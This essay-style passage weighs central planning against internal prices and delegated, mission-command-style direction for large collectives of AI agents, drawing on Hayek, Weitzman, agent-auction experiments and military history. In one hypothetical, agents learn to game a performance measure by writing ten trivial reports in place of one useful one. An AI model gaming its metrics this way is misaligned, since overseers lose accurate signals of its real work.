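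Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that planners could find the prices by trial and error. A planning board would start with any set of prices, then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus. If factories order 120 tonnes of steel at £50 a tonne and the mills supply only 100, the board tries £55. In a later essay, "The Computer and the Market", Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, though he admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

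Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that such calculations assume the planners already have the facts. Much useful knowledge is local, such as knowing about an idle machine, some spare stock or a half-empty ship. People on the spot have this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. They also need to fit their decisions in with everyone else's, and Hayek thought prices gave them enough information to do so. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

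The failure of Soviet planning does not settle whether a central planner can know enough, because the planners' motives also mattered. Acemoglu (2023) points out that Stalin had enough information and caused the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s by using it to extract as much grain as possible, not by miscalculating.

An AI collective inside a market economy can avoid Mises's problem by using outside prices. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, takes up an argument by the economist Murray Rothbard that a firm can plan successfully only while outside markets set prices for the goods it uses. A collective that buys its chips and electricity can therefore work out whether a project pays. It would lose this ability only if it grew so large that nobody else traded in what it needed. Getting enough knowledge to the centre becomes difficult at a much smaller size,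 for four reasons:

- There are too many facts for one reader.
- Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that those who have it cannot fully put it into words.
- Some facts do not exist until someone acts or chooses.
- People may have reasons to misreport what they know.

### The case for central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI will centralise decisions, because it makes tacit knowledge transferable and lets one decision-maker process far more facts. They use Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore's property-rights theory of the firm. No contract can cover every eventuality, so whoever owns an asset decides what happens in cases the contract leaves out. Owners also have more reason to put in effort, because they can still profit if the partnership breaks down. A café manager who owns her ovens can keep using what she has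 learned about local tastes even if she falls out with the franchise. If headquarters owned the ovens, she would leave with nothing, so she would have less reason to learn.

Headquarters can coordinate the cafés' decisions. In the model, joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and she could realise a share α of the original value alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this condition is met when joint direction raises the value of effort by more than 60%.

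This result changes if the managers cannot pass on their knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the ovens, because it cannot use them well without the managers, so the managers should own the ovens. AI reverses this by turning the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can own along with the ovens.

The model also allows for a headquarters that can follow only K of its N cafés. The condition then becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 1,000 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can follow 100 of them. If AI lets it follow all 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

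Most of the evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that spend more on information technology grow larger. This evidence fits their theory but is a weak test of it, because most of it predates powerful AI and a chain can increase its sales without taking decisions away from its shops.

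Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect control to stay dispersed where knowledge is hard to record, where rare situations provide little data to learn from, or where decisions cannot wait for a distant centre. A Mars rover has to act alone because signals take minutes to arrive. Even machines cannot write contracts for every contingency, so those on the spot need some authority of their own. The law may also require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy, though they add that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. Hayek held that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", so he would not have treated turbulence as a special case.

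Copies with a shared goal don't need to own the ovens to make an effort, so the model loses its main reason for local ownership. Who should decide then depends on whether the knowledge can reach the centre and whether the centre can use it. At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, doubts that it can. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), the company cites Hayek and blames the failure of central planning on the nature of productive knowledge rather than a lack of intelligence.

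### Ten billion tokens a day

Suppose each of a million instances records 10,000 tokens a day about what it has seen and done, for a total of 10 billion. A central AI that could read 10 million tokens at once, ten times as many as Claude Fable 5.2, would have room for ten tokens, or seven or eight words, from each instance. Hayek warned that statistics lump together things whose differences may matter for a decision, and shortening the records a thousandfold has the same problem. If the centre reads only that 980 of 1,000 vans are available, it won't know that the other 20 are the only refrigerated ones.

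The collective could instead use 1,000 readers, each reading the full records of 1,000 instances and sending the centre 10,000 tokens. At Fable's price, the reading would cost $80,000 a day, or 8 cents per instance. But these readers would be middle managers, as in Radner's model, so the centre would see only what they pass on. If two observations matter only in combination and come from two randomly chosen instances, the chance that the same reader sees both is about one in 1,000.

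With enough money, the collective could make sure that at least one reader sees each combination of records. It could divide the records into 2,000 blocks and assign a reader to every pair of blocks. For combinations of three records, it would need about 3,000 smaller blocks and a reader for every set of three blocks.

| What readers see together | Tokens read per day | Cost per day at $8 per million |
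|---|---|---|
| Each record once | 10 billion | $80,000 |
| Every two records | 20 trillion | $160 million |
| Every three records | 45,000 trillion | $360 billion |

Checking every pair would cost about $58 billion a year, which is within the $100 billion that Patel suggests for the central AI's thinking, but checking every group of three would cost roughly as much as the world economy produces. Patel also expects a firm to take in trillions of tokens a day, hundreds of times as many as in this example.

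A sensible centre would search the records instead of reading them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that models can already look up relevant facts in very large stores of data. A centre that suspected a faulty battery could find every mention of it within seconds, but it would first need a reason to suspect the battery. Patel's central executive could therefore examine any part of the firm closely, but not the whole firm at once. Training the central model on the records would avoid the context limit, but by the time training finished, the idle machine might be in use again.

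It is easier to send knowledge from the centre to the instances. If the centre writes a 10,000-token plan and every instance reads it, the collective again reads 10 billion tokens, but each instance reads only 10,000. Hayek described the same choice for economies, between giving a central authority all the dispersed knowledge and giving individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together.

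Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, raises a similar objection to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, and the local branches follow a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner that expertise and make headquarters less necessary. In a collective of copies, every worker already has the centre's general expertise, so the centre needs to send only its plans and news.

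### Knowledge that resists statement

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". Copying an AI removes much of the difficulty of passing on such knowledge, because a new instance gets its skills with the model's weights. A central AI with the same weights can share its workers' judgement even if none of them could explain it. But the weights do not contain what an instance noticed this morning in a particular place.

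Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, describes a bank manager meeting a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but she could not list all these cues. A planner might train a model on recordings of such meetings. Cosmos Institute concedes that AI has learned to drive, which Polanyi had used as an example of a skill that theory cannot teach. But it considers the manager's skill different in kind, because she interprets people through years of experience that no amount of processing can replace. AI's success with driving is a reason to doubt this, since no one had to put that skill into words first.

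The Cosmos Institute makes a better argument, which is that someone has to decide what to record. When a bank manager meets a business owner, the bank may keep the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake or the pauses between words. Recording more would help, but the centre would then have more to read. The manager can also ask another question and watch the owner's face, which a distant reader of the transcript cannot do. These are good reasons to let someone in the room decide, but that could be an AI instance with a camera and a microphone.

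### Facts that nobody has yet

Davidson quotes the economist Lynne Kiesling, who doubts that people could say, out of the blue, what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They find out at an airport, where the can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or at a café after a five-mile walk on a hot day. A central AI cannot collect this information in advance because the customers do not know it yet. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* describes economic calculation as "the discovery of contextual knowledge, not the computation of data".

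Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a cassette player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people came to want it partly because it existed.

AI models have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before, including the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which makes it hard to maintain Davidson's conclusion that AI cannot do an entrepreneur's work because it learns only from the past. Even so, an AI cannot test a new product by itself the way it can check a proof in Lean, because only customers can show whether they want a Walkman. A collective could think of 10,000 new products in an afternoon, but having a separate group of 1,000 people try each one would require ten million people, and the collective would have to wait for them to decide.

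The same applies to some of the collective's own work. The centre can order more trials of new methods and learn the results quickly, but neither it nor any instance knows whether a method works until an instance has tried it on a machine.

### Who still has a reason to misreport?

A factory manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's output has a reason to understate what the factory can make. Mises and Hayek mostly set such motives aside to concentrate on knowledge. Davidson accepts that delegating work to AI should remove this conflict of interest, because in his view machines are not opportunistic. He expects other costs to remain, such as those of communicating tacit knowledge, handling unforeseen conditions and correcting errors in the program.

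If the instances in a collective share a goal, they have no reason to mislead the centre. The centre can also read their records directly, whereas a planning board could not read a factory manager's thoughts. The centre still has to allow for mistaken reports.

People outside the collective still have reasons to mislead it. Suppliers may exaggerate their costs, customers may hide how much they would pay, and rivals may plant false information. Human Progress warns that people also change their behaviour to escape a planner's attention, for instance by hoarding or bartering, which makes the planner's data unreliable.

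### Can the centre keep up with its own workers?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect better models to increase the centre's capacity, but better models also make the workers more productive. Suppose a new model can read 100 million tokens at once instead of 10 million. If it also lets each of a million workers do ten times as much and record 100,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, the centre can still read only one in every thousand of the day's tokens at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a similar race, a "red queen" scenario in which machines themselves multiply the contingencies a plan must cover.

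The centre might try to predict what its workers will do instead of reading their reports. Unlike a human manager, it can run the same model on a worker's context to see what that worker would probably do. But it would first need the context, which contains the local knowledge it lacks. Each prediction would also take about as much computing as the worker's own thinking, so predicting all million workers would roughly double the total. A cruder model that predicts only results would need much less computing. A manager can expect a good engineer to repair a fault without knowing how, which is enough unless the method affects someone else's work.

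Rivals are harder to predict because they can respond to the prediction. Suppose the electric van company's central AI notices that its rival always matches a price cut after two weeks, and plans a sale that ends just before then. Once the rival understands the plan, it can match the next cut within a day. If the rival has an equally capable AI, each side has to predict what the other expects it to do. More computing power lets the company think further ahead, but it also lets the rival do so.

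Cosmos Institute extends this argument to whole economies. People's expectations change when someone observes them and intervenes, so a planner never has a fixed economy to measure. But people often react in ways that make a plan work better. Drivers change their routes when a city alters its traffic lights, and engineers can allow for that because most drivers only want to get home sooner. A rival, however, gains by doing what the planner did not expect, so the centre's knowledge is least reliable when it is competing against someone.

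## Should AI agents be directed by orders or by internal prices?

A centre that cannot read every record must still allocate work and computing among the instances. It can give orders, or it can set an internal price (a price used inside one organisation to allocate work or resources) and let the instances decide how much computing to use.

Prices in ordinary markets show how scarce something is and give people a reason to act on that information. If a collective's internal price for computing rises from $8 to $16 per million tokens, each group of agents can tell that others need computing more than before, and that it should drop any task worth less than the new price. Human managers might not drop such a task unless the cost came out of their own budget. AI copies that share a goal would drop it without that incentive, so they need prices only as information.

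### What remains to be solved when everyone shares a goal?

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams for this case, in drafts such as *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The theory covers who should decide what, who should know what, and which rule each member should follow given what it knows.

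Suppose two instances share a machine that only one can use at a time. Each has a job that is equally likely to be urgent, and worth £100, or not urgent, and worth £20. Each has information only about its own job. If both try to use the machine, both jobs fail. If each uses it only when its own job is urgent, the team earns £50 on average, because the two sometimes clash and sometimes leave the machine idle. If the first instance always uses the machine and the second never does, the team earns £60 on average, and no other rule without communication does better.

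Now suppose the first instance can tell the second whether its own job is urgent. The first uses the machine if its job is urgent and otherwise leaves the machine to the second, which raises the team's average earnings to £80. The team would earn no more if both instances had full information, so a reply would add nothing. The single message is worth sending if it costs less than the £20 it adds.

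In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) studied a manager who divides resources among many processes, each of which also needs a decision by a local manager. They compared a team in which everyone has full information with one in which only the resource manager does and each local manager knows only about its own process.

Internal prices can be easier to use in a larger collective. If 10,000 groups each need 100 units of computing on average, with an independent standard deviation of 50, the standard deviation of their total need is 0.5% of the average total. Each group can then predict how scarce computing will be with little information from the others. But copies of one model may not vary independently. If they all underestimate the same kind of task, they will run short at the same time.

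### When does a price work better than a quota?

The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with orders in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). His planner does not know exactly what production will cost, but the producers will find out. The planner must either fix the quantity in advance or fix a price and let the producers choose the quantity. The advantage of a price over a quota is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

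Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each unit is worth less than the last.

Suppose marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below the planner's estimate, so σ² = 4. If C″ = 2, producers facing a fixed price make one unit less when costs are high and one more when costs are low. This flexibility saves 1 on average, but it also makes output vary, which does more harm when B″ is larger in magnitude.

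| B″ | Saving from flexibility | Loss from varying output | Advantage of a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 (use a price) |
| −4 | 1 | 2 | −1 (use a quota) |

A price is therefore better when the benefit curve is flatter than the cost curve. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that the same rule holds for each of several governments that regulate pollution separately, if their uncertainties are independent.

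In an AI collective, the product can be computing that one group of agents gives up for others to use. The cost is the work the group then cannot do, which the group can judge better than the planner can. If the group uses a thousandth of the hardware, each unit it gives up is worth about the same to everyone else, so B″ is close to zero and a price works better. A price lets the group use more computing when it finds a promising lead. But if the collective must free most of a data centre for a product launch at noon, a quota is safer, because freeing too little would do great harm and freeing more than needed would achieve almost nothing. A quota is also safer if 1,000 groups are likely to make the same mistake and all demand more computing at once.

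Weitzman's planner cannot correct its choice in time, but AI agents may be able to report their costs within seconds. If these reports halve the planner's error in estimating costs, σ² and the advantage of choosing the better method both fall to a quarter of their previous values.

The planner could also issue quotas and let agents trade them. In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest found that quotas which firms can trade over time can produce the ideal allocation in every period, if the government keeps updating them. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that tradable quotas are never the best choice when the goods are complements. Tokens for writing code and tokens for testing it are complements, and if coders buy too many of the testers' tokens, the collective ends up with untested code.

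### Contracts, auctions and token budgets

Computer scientists had agents bid for work long before language models existed. In the contract net, which Reid Smith described in 1980, a manager announces a task, agents that could do it send bids, and the manager awards the task to the best bidder. The winner can then divide the task and take bids on the parts.

Bidding also uses compute. If 1,000 instances of Claude Fable 5.2 each read a 2,000-token announcement, the reading costs $16, or 20 times as much as having one instance read 50,000 tokens and write 10,000. A large collective can therefore announce most tasks only to a few likely candidates, and some part of the system has to keep track of which agents those are.

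Recent designs vary in what the agents bid and when they get paid:

- In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026), models bid for a task in advance, but the buyer settles payment only after checking the result.
- In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid with short plans, which the system scores for cost and value. This moved a substantial share of the work from the largest model to smaller ones.
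- In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents bid for the right to speak, according to the value of a message relative to its length. They learned to stay silent when the budget was small.

A planner that assigns tasks, as in Cursor's browser team, avoids the overhead of bidding, and a fixed token budget works like one of Weitzman's quotas. Letting agents trade their budgets can bring back that overhead. When agents could trade budgets in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), most of their coordination overhead came from negotiating transfers, and the rest came from waiting for the central agent. For two of the model families, allowing transfers made no detectable difference to accuracy.

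### Do markets of agents outperform managers?

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) builds a market in which each agent buys an unfinished task from the previous one, adds something and sells it on. The agent that completes the task collects the reward. If the final agent expects 10 cents and pays 8 for the evidence collected so far, the 8 cents go to the agent that found the last piece, which has already paid the agent before it. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) had six models bid for software repair tasks, then replaced the bidding with a central router that chose among the same models. Krishnan's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, published in Strange Loop Canon, also compared a market with a managing model, using 15 tasks of his own.

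| Task | Market | Central control |
|---|---|---|
| Research in separate news and reference sources | 73.4%, 0.102 cents per task | 48.4%, 0.035 cents |
| Questions that need facts from several texts | 85.0%, 0.344 cents | 84.8%, 0.042 cents |
| Olympiad mathematics | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| Software repair | 23 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Krishnan's mixed tasks | 7.2 out of 10, $1.34 in total | 6.7 out of 10, $5.33 |

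The largest difference, in the first row, depended on how the agents learned to bid. With another learning method, the same market succeeded only 40% of the time, less often than the single controller. The market's agents had practised bidding on earlier tasks, while the controller used a standard prompting method. The market was also partly centralised, since a central assessor scored each agent's relevance to the task and accounted for almost half the cost. A controller with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 78.8% of the time at about ten times the market's cost.

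In an earlier run of the same software repair market, Fradkin and Krishnan repaired 29 of the 50 programs, so the difference between 23 and 27 could easily be chance. The agents were also poor judges of their own ability. On a larger set of 93 tasks, all six models succeeded between 75% and 81% of the time, but their average predicted success rates ranged from 61% to 93%. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, they typically forecast only a fifth of the tokens they used. Gemini's overconfident bids won it tasks that other models might have done better. When each model saw a summary of its past record before bidding, the market repaired 28 programs.

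Agents seem better at following a market's rules than at knowing what to bid. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents behaved as the designers of such rules intend more consistently than people do.

Krishnan's market owed much of its success to second attempts by a different model, but a manager could also send a failed task to a different model. The market did best on reasoning problems, scoring 7.1 against 5.2 for the managing model, mainly because of one probability problem that only the market solved. A strong model working alone matched the market's overall score for $1.69. The single model won two of the five coding tasks and tied on a third, while the market and the managing model won one each. Krishnan thinks the single model did well at coding because the tasks suited one continuous line of thought. These results are weak evidence because there were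 only five tasks of each kind.

Markets are less useful for assigning work among identical copies, because the copies have the same abilities and bidding reveals less about them. Their contexts still differ, however. An instance that already has 100,000 tokens of background in its context should get the job, because an instance that still had to read them would cost 78 cents more. But a program that records what each instance has loaded could identify the right one without an auction.

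Selfish bidding creates further problems that copies with a shared goal can avoid. Gemp and colleagues simulated translators who bought and sold texts along a chain of languages. When only one agent could buy at a given step, it learned to offer almost nothing, so the agents before it could not cover their costs and the market collapsed. If selfish agents are exact copies, they compete away all profit and have no reason to take part. Copies with a shared goal need no profit and can bid what the work is worth.

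### Internal markets in human firms

When one division of a firm supplies another, the price it charges is a transfer price. Suppose a battery costs a division an extra £6 to make, and the division charges £12 while an outside supplier charges £10. The buying division saves £2 by going outside, but the firm loses £4. A transfer price of £6 would prevent this, but it would leave the supplying division without a profit, so its managers have a reason to exaggerate their costs. The economist Theodore Groves treated organisations whose members have their own aims as a separate problem from the theory of teams, whose members share a goal. Copies of an AI with a shared goal could report the £6 honestly. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, points out that human workers at a car maker may still mislead an AI agent that buys its parts by concealing how much a new part would raise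 their productivity.

The American retailer Sears is a prominent example of internal prices failing. From 2008 its chairman, Eddie Lampert, divided it into more than 30 units with separate profits, which had to bargain with each other for services. In 2013 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the units were working against one another. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, though it had also been losing customers to other shops for years. The oil company BP had more success around 2000, when its business units traded permits for greenhouse gas emissions. BP met its target of a 10% cut years before the 2010 deadline, but it is unclear how much the trading contributed. Carbon dioxide is much easier to trade than advice or advertising space because a tonne of it is the same in every business unit, and computing time is closer to carbon dioxide in this respect.

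### Could a common standard do the manager's work?

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that standard protocols will let large numbers of specialised agents work together with little management. Linking 1,000 services directly to one another means maintaining 499,500 connections, while linking each to a shared standard takes only 1,000. The cost of integration then grows in proportion to the number of services rather than its square. They expect firms to shrink in fields where knowledge changes quickly, because outside specialists can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. In stable fields, they expect AI to make firms larger.

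Someone must also check the results. In the model, checking a task that involves k agents costs bk^γ + dqk², where b and d are constants. The first term covers checks that people or programs can reuse, and it grows more slowly than k if γ is less than 1. The second covers conflicts between agents, where q is the share of the agents whose work must be consistent. If b and d are £1, γ is 0.5 and q is zero, checking costs about £3 for ten agents and £10 for 100. If q is 1%, those costs rise to about £4 and £110.

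Klein and Wieczorek say the advantage disappears if q rises with the number of services. By their own formula, it also disappears with a constant q once tasks involve many agents. They assume that γ is below 1 without deriving it. They have not tested their predictions that adding a service costs about the same however many exist and that coordination costs per task stay roughly stable as the number of services grows. Their evidence so far consists of anecdotes, such as how quickly developers can connect tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Both run Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of system.

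Even if they are right about integration, a central planner can get the same saving by requiring all its agents to use the same standard, so the saving is not a reason to prefer markets to orders.

### What keeps a planner right when it has no competitors?

Most large firms plan internally with little use of markets. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen notes that a company may outsource its cleaning, but the contractor doesn't auction each shift among the cleaners. He adds that computers now solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as assigning jobs to machines in a data centre. Planning is fast because managers can use detailed measures such as the number of daily users, but these measures may be wrong. Bankruptcy is a much slower measure and gives almost no information about which of a firm's decisions was at fault, but a firm cannot escape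 it indefinitely by fooling itself. Branwen concludes that fast internal planning needs a slow outer measure such as bankruptcy to correct it.

He compares this to how DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag. Each agent learned quickly from points it earned during a match, but an agent could collect many points and still lose. DeepMind therefore also selected among 30 agents by which ones won, and changed what counted as a reward for their successors.

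In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) added bankruptcy to a market of AI agents. Each agent pays the previous one for the right to act, plus a regular rent. The system removes agents that run out of money and makes variants of the rich ones. In a mathematics test with a small Llama model, the best run raised the agents' accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without their restrictions. The average run reached only 43.9%. The rewards came from problems with known answers, so the agents could not earn money by meeting a mistaken standard of their own.

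A collective with no competitors would lack the external measure of performance that profit and loss provide. Suppose it judges its research by the number of reports finished, and its agents learn to write ten trivial reports instead of a useful one. A company that sold such reports would lose customers to a rival, but the collective's customers have nowhere else to go. A shared goal does not help, because all the copies would pursue the same mistaken target.

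The collective could make its divisions compete, and *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests giving better-performing departments more capital and computing power. But if the centre chooses how to measure performance and chooses badly, the divisions will compete to meet the wrong standard. Physical tests are harder to fool, because whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on what the centre believes, but they cannot show whether anyone needed the bridge. To find that out, the collective would need people outside it who can refuse what it makes and take resources away from it.

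## What does military command show about acting together with little communication?

Orders and internal prices are useful only if they reach the agents in time. Armies have long had to act together when messages arrive late or not at all. Like an AI collective, an army has many members and one stated purpose, and it often has to decide quickly. It also faces an opponent who tries to disrupt its communications and mislead it, as a rival might do to a collective.

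### Two responses to missing information

The military historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), describes an endless search for certainty about the enemy and the surroundings. He found that the telegraph, radio and helicopter all gave commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of 1996 US Marine Corps doctrine, quotes his view that an organisation with too little information for its task can respond only by processing more information or by redesigning itself and the task so that it needs less. If it does neither, its performance will fall.

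In detailed command, reports flow to the top, where a commander decides what everyone should do and issues precise orders. Commanders using mission command state what they want to achieve and let their subordinates decide how. The Prussian army developed this second method in the nineteenth century and called it Auftragstaktik. According to the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the Prussian chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke thought that no plan could reliably extend beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on more of his subordinates' tasks than he can do.

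Suppose a company sees a gap in the enemy's line that will close in half an hour. Under detailed command, its report goes up through battalion and brigade to division, and the order comes back the same way. If each of the five stops on the way up and back takes ten minutes, the order arrives 20 minutes too late. Under mission command, the company commander can decide in ten minutes. An AI headquarters would respond sooner, but an AI opponent might also close the gap sooner.

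The Marine Corps chapter treats such speed as a large advantage, because the slower side's actions fit the situation less and less well. Hill and Niemi (2017) reply in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that quick decisions help only if they are good, and that a commander can also slow the enemy down. The Roman general Fabius did this by avoiding a decisive battle with Hannibal.

### What a mission order contains

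A mission order states the purpose of an operation, the intended outcome and the limits, but leaves the method to the subordinate. The table compares a letter from the Union general Ulysses Grant to William Sherman during the American Civil War with an order that the electric van company might give some of its agents.

| Element | Grant to Sherman, April 1864 | A possible order to a group of AI agents |
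|---|---|---|
| Purpose | All parts of the army work together towards a common centre | Launch the new van before the rival can respond |
| Desired end state | Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the enemy's war resources damaged | Batteries for 10,000 vans in the warehouse by 1 June |
| Limits | Send Grant a plan of operations as early as possible | Spend no more than $50 million |
| Freedom over method | Sherman carries out the work in his own way | The group chooses the suppliers and the terms |

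Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. He could work this out because he knew how his campaign fitted into the overall plan. In the same way, agents that know why the batteries matter can judge whether to pay extra for early delivery if a supplier goes bankrupt.

The US Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember the commander's intent, and advises that a statement of intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. How much the Army delegates depends on the operation. Headquarters closely controls the landing of troops by air because it requires precise timing, but leaves much more to the units involved in a pursuit.

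### When delegation worked and when it failed

In August 1915 the Russian officer Aleksandr Svechin commanded a regiment during a long retreat. Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* retells two episodes from his memoir. In one, headquarters ordered him to stay forward and support a neighbouring corps. Because the situation had changed, he had already begun to withdraw hours before the order arrived, and headquarters reprimanded him for disobeying. In the other, on the night of 29 August, his regiment had to withdraw to a new line while communications were failing and headquarters had no clear picture of events. His battalion commanders organised the move so well that Svechin mostly watched, and the regiment arrived in good order with its equipment. This is Svechin's own account, but it fits the theory, since the people with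 the best information made the decisions.

Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign shows that units with a shared goal and plenty of freedom can still fail to coordinate their movements with each other. General Moshe Dayan gave orders by pointing out the Suez Canal on a map, giving a unit its line of advance and 48 hours to get there, and telling it not to ask for more men or vehicles. This left him almost no means of influencing the battle. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later admitted that without a strong controlling hand, "our capacity for misadventure [was] limitless".

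Central control has sometimes been essential. Hill and Niemi point out that the Macedonian phalanx worked only if everyone kept formation, so its parts could not make independent decisions. They suggest moving control up the chain of command when a failure would have serious strategic consequences, when problems are complex or when there are few operations to direct. They suggest moving it down when decisions are urgent, communications are poor, local details matter or many operations are under way at once. By these criteria, a collective with a million separate tasks should delegate most of them but keep central control of any step that could ruin the whole project.

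The war in Ukraine provides evidence both for and against delegating authority. Bondar (2025) writes in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* that central directives alone could not contain rapid Russian advances along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. Ukraine's leaders gave small units and junior officers wide authority, which let them respond quickly.

Independent units can also get in each other's way. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, based on three years of visits to Ukrainian forces, describes drone teams that had two hours to attack a set of targets at Pokrovsk in January 2025. Their own battalion had arranged its jamming to let the drones fly, but neighbouring units had not, and the operation took eight hours. Coordinating jamming centrally did not solve the problem, because it overloaded the higher headquarters and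 paralysed the lower ones. Friendly jamming caused much less trouble when neighbouring companies coordinated directly. For an AI collective, this suggests letting each group coordinate with a few neighbours, rather than isolating the workers, as Cursor did, or letting everyone talk to everyone. If each of a million groups coordinates with four neighbours, there are only two million links.

### Do subordinates understand what their commander wants?

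Lawrence Shattuck, an American army officer and researcher, tested this in the 1990s with four battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from above and spent a week writing his own. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs and explain them to him. Shattuck then gave each company commander two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion's wider aim. In the other, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. He compared the company commanders' decisions with what their battalion commanders expected them to do.

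The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions (53%) as matching their intent. Three of these matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had expected, but he accepted them because the company commander's reasoning was broadly right. If these six are not counted as matches, the rate falls to 11 of 32 (34%).

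The officers had worked together for between one week and 21 months, and longer acquaintance did not seem to help. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement of intent. Some stuck to their assigned mission after a major event nearby had made it less important, and some disagreed with their superior about what terms such as "delay" meant.

With only four battalions, the true rate is very uncertain, and a decision that a superior did not expect may still be a good one. But the result is worrying for any plan that needs several units to respond correctly. If four companies each have an independent 53% chance of acting as intended, all four will do so only 8% of the time. If each has a 34% chance, the chance that all four will is about 1%, and if each has a 95% chance, it is 81%.

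AI agents should avoid some of these failures, because they can reread the order before every decision and copies of one model are likely to understand "delay" in the same way. Their failure rate may also be lower, since He estimates that about one brief in sixteen led agents to miss the purpose of their work. But Shattuck's test was harder, because it included only situations that the orders did not cover. Developers could repeat his experiment by giving a planner and its workers the same unexpected reports and comparing their answers.

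### Can copies act together without messages?

Some military problems come from being human. A map can show a general where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in the past two days or whether the soldiers are too frightened to move. When Svechin confronted his division commander about the reprimand, he learned that the commander approved of what he had done and that headquarters had written it mainly to protect itself in a dispute with another formation. Copies of an AI do not get tired or afraid, and they do not need to protect their careers or outdo a rival unit.

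Copying also weakens Hill and Niemi's main objection to mission command, which is that good judgement is rare. They argue that modern communications could let a brilliant commander direct distant units. An AI collective can instead put a copy of its best commander in every unit. Each copy then has the same judgement as the centre and knows its surroundings better, which favours delegation.

Copies may also be able to predict each other. The Marine Corps chapter calls mutual understanding with very little exchange of information "implicit communication", and soldiers train together for years to achieve it. A copy can instead work out what it would do in another's place. Suppose two instances lose contact and need to meet at one of ten depots. If each picks at random, they will meet 10% of the time. If both have the same map and reason in the same way, they may meet nearly every time.

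Identical reasoning is less useful when the copies need to do different things. If ten copies see ten gaps in a defence and all judge the same gap to be the most urgent, they will all go there and leave nine open. The developer can prevent this by numbering the copies in advance and telling each to take the gap whose rank matches its number. The copies can then cover every gap without exchanging messages, provided they rank the gaps in the same order.

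Copies may not choose the same plan if they have seen different things. Suppose the right plan depends on whether a bridge is still standing, and each of ten copies has an independent 90% chance of observing this correctly. All ten will be right only 35% of the time. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* warns of a similar risk that dispersed forces will fall into "distributed incoherence". Copies can reduce this risk by basing any choice that must match the others' on what they all knew before losing contact, and using new observations only for choices that affect nobody else. However, they will then sometimes continue with a plan that most of them can see is out of date.

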